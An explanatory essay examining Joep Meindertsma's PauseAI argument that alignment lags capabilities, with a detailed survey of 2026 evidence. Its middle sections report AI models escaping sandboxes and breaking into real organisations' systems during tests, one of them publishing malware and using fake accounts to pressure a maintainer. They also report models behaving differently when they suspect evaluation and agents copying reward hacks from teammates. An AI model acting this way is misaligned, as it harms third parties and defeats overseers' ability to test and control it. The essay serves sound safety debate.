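# Joep Meindertsma's doubt that AI alignment will be solved in time

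## Who is Joep Meindertsma, and why does he doubt that alignment will be solved in time?

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for governments to halt development of the most capable general AI systems. He argues that nobody knows how to make sure an AI far smarter than people reliably does what they want, and that companies are racing to build one anyway.

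Joep Meindertsma is a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for online democracy. He was running the software firm Ontola.io when he talked to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024). He told Greenberg that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an interesting abstraction, a problem that would arise after his lifetime. That changed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For roughly two months he cried every few days, and he compared the process to taking in a grave diagnosis. He put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, a place and date given by both PauseAI's *About Us* and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Seven people came to the first protest, in Brussels. He now chairs the group's global board. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes,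 a former machine-learning engineer whose appointment PauseAI announced in the newsletter *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* (around December 2025).

### Alignment, control, capabilities and superintelligence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Control is people's ability to stop or correct the system, whatever its goals are. People can control a misaligned system if its off switch works, and a system can be aligned even if nobody can stop it.

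Meindertsma and Otto Barten, who directs the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory and sits on PauseAI's board, stressed this difference in a TIME op-ed, "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction", published on July 20, 2023 (TIME's author page, *Otto Barten*). They write that the leading companies do not expect to control a superintelligent system and hope to give it good values instead. Their evidence is a remark by Richard Ngo, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who doubted that anyone could secure every setting in which such a system might run. One researcher's doubt is weak evidence of what all the companies believe. Meindertsma uses "alignment" and "control" more loosely when speaking off the cuff. He told Clearer Thinking that OpenAI's months of extra training had made GPT-4 more aligned, "basically more controllable by humans".

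A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically every task. Greenberg put a common complaint about the term to Meindertsma, that intelligence is many separate skills, so it makes little sense to imagine turning a single dial up to "super". Greenberg's example was GPT-4, which already knew more than any human but was still worse than most people at other things. Meindertsma mostly agreed. He suggested picturing a chart with a spike for each skill, on which GPT-4 has one shape and a person another. Some possible shapes would be very dangerous, and a system could have one of them without beating people at everything. He thinks people spend too much effort defining superintelligence and too little asking which capabilities (what a system is able to do, as distinct from what it tends to do) are dangerous.

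### The argument

Meindertsma considers the matter urgent because AI might start improving itself. He and Barten reason in their op-ed that an AI able to do most human work could also do AI research. It would then improve AI, the improved AI would do better research, and nobody has established a scientific limit to the process. They call this an intelligence explosion and expect it to end in superintelligence. A superintelligence could harm people without wanting to. Humans have wiped out many species as a side effect of growing food and expanding their economies, and Barten and Meindertsma expect a superintelligence with the wrong goal to treat humanity in much the same way. Resisting it would be like playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict his moves.

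A commenter on the reposted op-ed objected to the chess comparison. The commenter argued that the cleverer side often loses from a bad enough starting position, and said they could beat a top chess program that had no queen. They added that we know Carlsen's strength from a long record of games, whereas no human has ever fought a superintelligence. These objections seem right, and they lower the odds of the worst outcome, but they don't change the question of alignment, since nobody would want to rely on winning the fight.

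The op-ed's first reason for pessimism is that people disagree about values. What Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants from a superintelligence may differ completely from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. Democracy is the best method anyone has for combining such wishes, but Barten and Meindertsma doubt that today's national governments could steer such a powerful system. They add that people are bad at foreseeing side effects even when they agree on a goal. The inventors of steam and combustion engines, for example, did not see climate change coming. These worries are about how people would direct the system, so they would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem of making it follow orders.

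On that second matter, the op-ed argues that nobody can make even existing large neural networks reliably do what anyone wants. It ties this to inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. For example, suppose a program learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. It earns a reward for reaching the coin and becomes very good at it. When the designer moves the coin to the middle, the program jumps every pit, runs past the coin and stops at the right-hand wall. During training, "go right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin", so nothing pushed the program towards one goal over the other. The program has lost none of its skill, which is worrying because a very capable system with the wrong goal will pursue it capably.

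Barten and Meindertsma write that this has already happened in existing AI, though they describe no case. They also stretch the term to cover unreliable behaviour, which often has more ordinary causes. A model that gets a sum wrong or misreads a question is not pursuing some other goal. The claim that models are unreliable is therefore much easier to support than the claim that they pick up wrong goals, which the catastrophic scenario requires.

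They then cite OpenAI's *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), which described the technical problem as an "open research question" that the company was putting a lot of effort into. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to sound confident, so this is good evidence that nobody had an answer in 2023, though not of how long an answer would take. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, gave a more recent view in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. According to Reed's (2026) summary, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI passes the human level. Irving also thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He works on the problem himself, and his view is close to Meindertsma's worry.

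Engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The op-ed argues that this works only when the errors are survivable. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence is a disaster, there is no second attempt, and Barten and Meindertsma think people lack the experience to get something so complex right the first time. Their argument probably depends on this point more than any other, and it has a weakness. Each model that companies release before superintelligence is also a trial, so if capabilities grow in small steps, researchers get many chances to find out how alignment fails while the failures still do little harm. Greenberg raised this objection and said Altman probably believes it. Meindertsma said he could understand wanting to iterate, but did not think it explained how the companies behave. In his view, they release models quickly because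 they want to win.

He illustrates that pressure with two releases from 2023. OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before making it public with a detailed safety report. Google, which the op-ed calls "panicked", then released a rival model, PaLM 2, without mentioning similar tests. When he retold the story to Clearer Thinking, he named the hurried product as Bard, Google's chatbot, but this slip hardly affects his argument. More importantly, a company may run tests without mentioning them, and one pair of releases cannot establish a trend. The mechanism is still plausible, because a company that spends seven months on testing gives less careful rivals that time to catch up. Greenberg added that the careful company's published work may help them do so.

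Meindertsma said in the podcast that developers cannot tell in advance what their next model will be able to do. He recalled Altman describing such predictions as a fun guessing game around the office. The cost of training makes the problem worse, he said, because companies want a big improvement from each expensive run and so make one large jump where a series of small steps would be safer. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves after training, are likely to miss some capabilities, and users can later add new ones by connecting the model to other software or giving it a long-term memory. He pointed out that GPT-4 had become far more powerful in this way.

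This affects whether developers can learn by trial and error. If a new model can differ sharply from the one before, lessons from the old model may not carry over, and developers could face something like a first try on a dangerous system without having planned it. If progress is smooth, the objection that developers get many low-stakes trials is much stronger. Critics of a pause say progress is smooth, and that apparent leaps flatten out when researchers choose a better measure. Both sides may be partly right. A developer can often forecast a model's average score quite well and still fail to foresee which particular skills will emerge, and Meindertsma worries about particular skills, such as finding holes in software.

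These arguments don't establish when superhuman AI will arrive. Meindertsma noted in April 2024 that AI researchers' estimates of its arrival had shortened very quickly since GPT-3 and GPT-4, and he put the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous system at more than 1 percent. He did not say how he got the figure. It is also nearly impossible to test, because several harmless training runs in a row would be likely even if the risk were 1 percent. PauseAI's *FAQ* is vaguer about timing. It says that superintelligence might take months or decades, and that people should act as though they have little time.

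### Jailbreaks and "provably not safe"

Meindertsma wants companies to stop building more powerful models until AI can be "provably safe". He means that someone could guarantee mathematically that the system will not do very unsafe things, such as pursuing its own aims while resisting shutdown, or helping to make a biological weapon. He told Greenberg that current systems are "provably not safe", and Greenberg asked whether anybody had proved it.

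He answered by pointing to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as making racist remarks or explaining how to build a bomb. He said that users had jailbroken virtually every large language model companies had released by early 2024, and that the models therefore demonstrably break the rules they are supposed to follow.

Meindertsma's logic is sounder than it may look. Proving a model safe would require showing that no prompt can produce a forbidden answer, while one prompt that does is enough to prove it unsafe. A jailbreak is such a prompt, so in this sense every jailbroken model has been proven unsafe. However, he changes what counts as forbidden. His definition of safety rules out rogue AI and weapons of mass harm, but his proof counts any answer the developer told the model to refuse, including a racist remark, which is far less serious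 than a takeover.

Greenberg pointed out that even a flashlight is not provably safe, because you could kill someone by hitting them over the head with it, yet nobody wants to ban flashlights. Any usable standard therefore needs a threshold for how much harm is too much. Meindertsma agreed. He said a provably safe AI might only have to be one that cannot escape human control, or perhaps it should be much safer than that. He did not know where to set the threshold and would leave that to mathematicians and people with a strong background in AI safety.

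The AI researcher Nora Belrose had raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that people who cite jailbreaks confuse alignment with resistance to attack. A con artist can talk an honest bank clerk into a bad transfer even though the clerk never meant to steal. Belrose holds that a model can likewise be trying to do what its operators want and still fall for a clever prompt, as even the best people sometimes fall for manipulation. Belrose also thinks that hardening a model can backfire if the model comes to treat its users as enemies, and gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which once told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming that person.

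Belrose is right that jailbreaks are poor evidence for rogue AI, which is the part that matters most for Meindertsma's larger story. A jailbroken model does what a user asks against its developer's wishes, while a rogue AI does something nobody asked for. No number of jailbreaks would show that a model has picked up a hidden goal the way the game-playing program did. How far the objection applies beyond that depends on what alignment includes. If alignment means only trying to do what the operator wants, jailbreaks fall outside it, but if it also includes keeping to the limits people set, a model that drops those limits under pressure has an alignment problem of a kind, though a less sinister one.

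A narrower claim remains, that developers had every reason to want their models to follow the rules they set, but could not enforce those rules against determined users. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Meindertsma's own example is finding software flaws that the program's makers have not yet discovered. He estimated in 2024 that finding one cost about $100,000. If an AI could find them for a few cents each, attackers would have the advantage, since defenders need weeks to repair their systems. A jailbreak is therefore much more serious on a model with that skill than on a weak one, where it might only produce an offensive joke. This answers the flashlight objection reasonably well, because a flashlight never gets any stronger. It also fits the position of his organisation, PauseAI, which does not regard current models as a threat to human survival and expects that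 most of the next ones won't be either, but fears that somebody will eventually build one that is.

### What he concedes

Greenberg found a harder problem with provable safety. An AI that can find flaws in your code can also find them in someone else's, and it has no way of knowing whose code it is looking at. He asked how anyone could guarantee that it would use the skill only for good. Meindertsma called this a very good point. He acknowledged that some people think provably safe AI is impossible for such reasons, and said he was not convinced that anyone could build it. He told Greenberg that he had "no idea how to build it" and could not define it exactly. He also agreed that this leaves the conditions for ending a pause vague.

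This is a large admission from someone who wants to make proof the condition for going ahead. If the guarantee is unattainable, a pause that waits for it would never end. But at one point he asked only for agreement that developers can proceed "to some degree, safely enough", a much weaker standard than mathematical proof, which some system might meet.

He also doesn't claim to have shown that alignment is impossible. His most categorical line is in the op-ed he wrote with Barten, where they say of the road to superintelligence, "We will not be able to navigate it safely." But they also demand that researchers decisively solve the technical problem before development continues, and they end by predicting that humanity will find a solution. Speaking for himself in Clearer Thinking, he was milder. He said that training a new large model is "probably safe", with a growing chance of catastrophe,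 and that the people working on safety need more time. He would not seek more time for them if he believed their task was hopeless. He doubts that they will finish in time, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who want to keep building.

Meindertsma's latest known statement of the case, from July 2025, reaches the same conclusion with a different emphasis. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he says that PauseAI's main goal is to keep AI from becoming good enough to contribute meaningfully to AI research, because models far smarter than people would follow. He judged that models at the time were not there yet but were getting close quickly. He also asked whether you would board a test flight if the plane's engineers gave it a 14 percent chance of crashing. That figure is the average risk of very bad outcomes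 from superintelligence that AI researchers gave in a survey. PauseAI itself reports that the median answer was 5 percent, so a minority of very worried respondents pulls the average up, though most people would presumably also refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

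## Has alignment research kept pace with AI capabilities since 2023?

Meindertsma's claim that safety research is falling behind is hard to test because alignment, unlike capabilities, has no common unit of measurement. Capabilities have benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which anyone can compare models. A model that refuses more dangerous requests than its predecessor has improved in one respect, but nobody knows how many such improvements would make a superintelligence safe, or whether any number would. It is therefore better to ask separately whether present models behave better than earlier ones, and whether anyone can show that a superhuman model would behave well.

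Capabilities have grown very fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Skill at AI research matters most to Meindertsma, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured it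 in *TasteVal* (October 2026) by having models design experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and comparing them with 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and that efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

### Do newer models behave better?

Developers have made progress against jailbreaks. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, look for "universal" jailbreaks that get round a model's rules in general. The UK government reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so Meindertsma's point that developers cannot enforce their own rules still holds.

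The most striking figures for improvement come from tests of what a model does when a barrier is weak. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. In one such test, Anthropic gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside it that would help finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). In tests of this kind, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

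That is a large drop in a matter of months, but comparing with Mythos 5 exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly on related tests, and Opus 5.5, which came out before Mythos 5.2, had already scored 3.3 percent. The result also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. According to O'Rahilly and Kaviani, recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, and have improved mostly in what they do next. Simple precautions also help, and some reduce how often models reach outside by as much as 96 percent.

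Nobody can extend this comparison back to 2023. GPT-4 could hardly have broken out of anything, so it would have done well on such a test whether or not it was aligned.

### The 2026 incidents during testing

Models also misbehaved outside simulations that year. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test required the model to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

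Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model thought it was looking at a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

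Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

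The catastrophe Meindertsma fears would require more than this. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Unlike the game-playing program, Mythos 5 pursued the goal it had been given, but it ignored limits that a sensible person would have respected. This is a serious alignment failure, but only weak evidence that models acquire hidden goals of their own.

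It is stronger evidence about the state of testing. Anthropic's audits before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation, so it built one afterwards. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's statements about a simulation led them to the same conclusion.

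UK AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, during hacking tests for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems, usually less pronounced, in other companies'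 models. Also in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

These events offer some reassurance to people who trust trial and error, because the failures were survivable, researchers studied them, and the next models did better on the new tests. But the researchers learned what to test for only after the models had broken into real systems. Meindertsma fears this order of events because a later failure may not be survivable.

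### Models that suspect a test

Newer models may also have scored better because they noticed they were being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this or improved training explains the better behavior, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI later found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

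When a model behaves well because it suspects a test, this shows that it can tell what is expected, but reveals little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. With real people involved, they might have been more careful, or they might have convinced themselves that the surroundings were still simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

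A model could consider that it might be in a test and then act just as it would have anyway. The effect on behaviour is what matters, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has not reported it. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. However, its report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how large the changes were or whether they made the model look better or worse. The complaint seems fair, because without that information readers can't tell how far to trust a figure like 3.1 percent.

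Developers also use the models to help build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software for their own evaluations, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage those evaluations. There is no sign that either did.

### Why the risk is still low

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change it explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the reasoning behind the new rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to do catastrophic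 harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This was a fairly light review that relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The conclusion is reassuring about mid-2026 models but rather alarming about their successors. If a model is safe mostly because its capabilities are limited, each gain in capabilities removes some of that safety, and alignment research has to replace it.

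### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Most alignment tests examine one model working alone, though companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents behave in teams, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty check that it could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the check or report the fault.

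Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. That rose to 94 percent after they saw a teammate cheat and the system accept it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 percent) still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

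Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Some agents may also have copied the cheat simply because their teammate's code showed them how to pass. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

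The differences between models are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so at least one developer has a model that resists copying cheats in this test. That may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A model given the same instructions could look honest when tested alone and cheat nearly every time when tested with others, which should worry testers.

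### The hacking forecast

Enough time has passed to assess one of Meindertsma's fears from 2023, that AI would make hacking so cheap that society might collapse. That year, Clark Barrett of Stanford University told WIRED that cyber weapons developed by AI were not plausible.

Later events have undercut Barrett's answer. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack roughly thirty targets, a few of them successfully. Running an attack is not quite the same as developing a weapon, but Mythos 5 later came much closer to that when it published its own malicious software and used the results to enter a real company's database. UK AISI finds that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone is doubling every few months, and that the doubling is speeding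 up. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding software flaws.

Meindertsma was right about the capability, but the social collapse he predicted has not happened so far. He expected defenders to be too slow, but some developers have given them a head start. Anthropic, for example, gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted, and put the same abilities into a security product for business customers. This helps only while other developers with comparable models are similarly careful, so his worry about attackers still applies.

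### No reliable method, or a widening gap?

The evidence is much stronger for the first of Meindertsma's two claims, that nobody has a reliable method. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". Anthropic, despite its commercial incentive to say otherwise, calls it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave once people are using it. If developers can't yet do that for models they have already built, they can't vouch for how a superhuman one would behave.

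His second claim, that the gap is widening, depends on which gap he means. Testing and oversight have probably fallen further behind AI capabilities. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which drew on more than 100 experts, concluded that methods for testing AI and managing its risks had not kept pace with the technology. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

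Meanwhile, AI research is speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automating AI research by July 2026. Meindertsma had said a year earlier that models were getting close to contributing meaningfully to such research, which looks about right.

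Recent model behaviour fits Meindertsma's account less well. Jailbreaks take longer to find, and Anthropic's newest models do less harm in its tests than Mythos 5 did, even though they are more capable. Some of that improvement may disappear when a model believes nobody is testing it, but probably not all of it. These results suggest that the gap between capabilities and alignment is not widening on every front, so the claim that researchers lack a reliable method is safer than the claim that the gap is widening.

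## Why does he want to slow capabilities instead of waiting for safety research?

Meindertsma wants more safety research, and he wants a pause mainly to give researchers more time to do it. Under the pause he proposes, governments would stop companies from training more capable frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) until agreed safety conditions are met. Models already in use would stay legal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had asked for a six-month halt in an open letter, but he told Clearer Thinking that a pause should last as long as it takes to make AI safe. He said he would campaign for a better strategy if he saw one. PauseAI's leaders take the same view today. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal".

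### Why stop early?

Meindertsma argues that nobody can go back once somebody has built a superhuman AI. A government can lift a pause, so he would rather risk pausing unnecessarily.

He is right that the two mistakes differ, but he overstates the contrast. Delay also does some permanent harm, for example to a patient who dies waiting for a drug that stronger AI would have helped find. And most training runs are reversible, since a company can delete a model it dislikes. Only a run that produces something people can't shut down is irreversible, so his argument also depends on nobody being able to tell in advance which run that will be.

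He described this to Greenberg as a choice about how much risk to accept. If governments wait until the median forecast for superhuman AI, they have roughly an even chance of acting too late. They could instead act by the date when forecasters see a 10 percent chance of superhuman AI, or as soon as the next training run has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous AI. He chose 1 percent, and in April 2024 he thought the world had already passed it. The figure may come from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Barten and Meindertsma had quoted Tallinn as saying he had never met anyone at an AI company who put the risk of a next-generation model destroying the planet below 1 percent.

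If companies have completed 30 comparable training runs since he said this, and each carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them would be about 74 percent. It would take about 300 harmless runs to make the 1 percent figure look implausible. The record does count against much higher estimates, because at 10 percent per run the chance of 30 harmless runs would be only about 4 percent.

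That assumes "dangerous" means able to cause a global catastrophe. Meindertsma also uses the word for skills such as hacking, where the danger is much closer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which the company's rules require safeguards even during development.

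The two meanings imply very different trade-offs. A 1 percent chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any benefit a single new model could offer. A 1 percent chance of a model that is very good at hacking might be worth taking if defenders get to use it first. Meindertsma agreed that stopping too early would sacrifice valuable innovation, so his threshold makes most sense for the extinction risk. That is also the risk for which the threshold is hardest to check.

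### Why not test models before release?

Meindertsma thinks it is worthwhile to test AI models before they are released to the public. But if governments let companies train whatever they like and only test the result, he thinks the tests come too late, because the dangerous model already exists. Someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or leak them, as happened with Meta's Llama, or something could go wrong inside the company. The tests may also miss some of the model's abilities.

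The 2026 break-ins support him on this point. They happened during testing, so a rule about release would not have prevented them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta reported similar incidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly reflects the need for rules before release, since its Critical rules apply whether or not the company plans to release the model. But they take effect only after someone has built a model that reaches the threshold.

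Meindertsma's alternative also has a problem, because if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a regulator can't know before training whether a run is dangerous. He accepts this and would treat everything above a set threshold as dangerous, which means stopping some harmless models. His co-author Barten has since proposed a conditional pause in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. It would begin only when government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. That would avoid stopping too early, but it relies on the institutes noticing the danger in time, and Meindertsma doubts they would.

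He doesn't expect companies to hold back on their own either. He guesses that leaders such as Sam Altman think "rather me than somebody else". He also recalled that Elon Musk said he would press a button to pause AI if he had one, then started another AI company because he didn't. AiNews quotes a 2025 clause in OpenAI's safety rules that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

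### How long would a pause have to be?

A pause helps only if it slows capabilities more than it slows alignment research. Meindertsma gave Greenberg no numbers for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a dangerous capability is T = 3 years away at today's rate of progress, and alignment needs S = 8 more years of research at today's rate. Without a pause, the danger arrives five years before the solution. During a pause of n years, alignment research runs at a fraction r of its present rate and capabilities at a fraction c. When the pause ends, alignment needs another S − rn years and the dangerous capability is T − cn years away. Alignment gets there first, or at least ties, if

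n(r − c) ≥ S − T

provided that the pause ends before the capability arrives (cn ≤ T).

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the pause must last 10 years. In that time, researchers finish seven of their eight years of work and capabilities advance by two of their three years, so each has one year left. If r is no greater than c, no pause is long enough.

Even an r above c may not be enough, because capabilities keep creeping forward and eventually arrive during the pause itself. For any pause to work, r divided by c must be at least S divided by T, or about 2.7 in this example. Small changes therefore make a large difference:

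| Alignment rate (r) | Capabilities rate (c) | Shortest pause that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.25 years |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | None: the capability arrives after 10 years, with one year of alignment work left |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | None: the capability arrives after 15 years, with half a year of alignment work left |

The example gives Meindertsma another reason to stop early. If governments wait two years, T falls to 1 and S to 6. The difference is still five years, so the pause would still have to last 10 years. But at c = 0.2 the dangerous capability would arrive after five, so governments would have to hold c to roughly 0.12 or less.

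The dispute is over r and c. Critics who believe that alignment research needs ever stronger models expect a low r. Meindertsma expects controls on computer chips to keep c low. A little evidence on r comes from August 2026, when OpenAI stopped many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so a halt can favour that work, though some of it apparently had to wait too.

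### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI's written proposal is largely a plan for keeping c low. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve new training runs and releases. Companies could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. The rule applied to systems that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 FLOPs (arithmetic operations) in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. It did not cover narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images.

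A threshold set at GPT-4 soon became dated, and by February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had stopped naming the model and was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The threshold hardly changed. PauseAI kept the limits on parameters and FLOPs, and it replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which GPT-4 had scored about the same.

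Today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-4. Because the proposal restricts training but leaves existing models in use, a pause that began now would freeze capabilities at a much higher level than Meindertsma wanted in 2023 and leave less room for leaks. Da Rui and Fournes now describe the goal as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, without tying it to a particular model.

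Greenberg asked what would stop the worst actors, such as lawbreaking companies or less cautious countries, from continuing and taking the lead. Meindertsma called this "definitely a risk" if governments pause carelessly. He said fines would not be enough, and governments must make dangerous training physically hard by tracking the chips it requires. Nvidia designs nearly all of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* suggests that any one of the three could cause a pause by stopping work. That seems too optimistic, because companies could keep training with the chips they already own. PauseAI's proposal therefore adds inspections of data centres, monitoring of their energy use and rewards for whistleblowers.

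A more detailed treaty draft suggests how strict enforcement might have to be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* says that countries would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the draft would work technically if countries adopted it today. They warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it, and that the political will does not yet exist.

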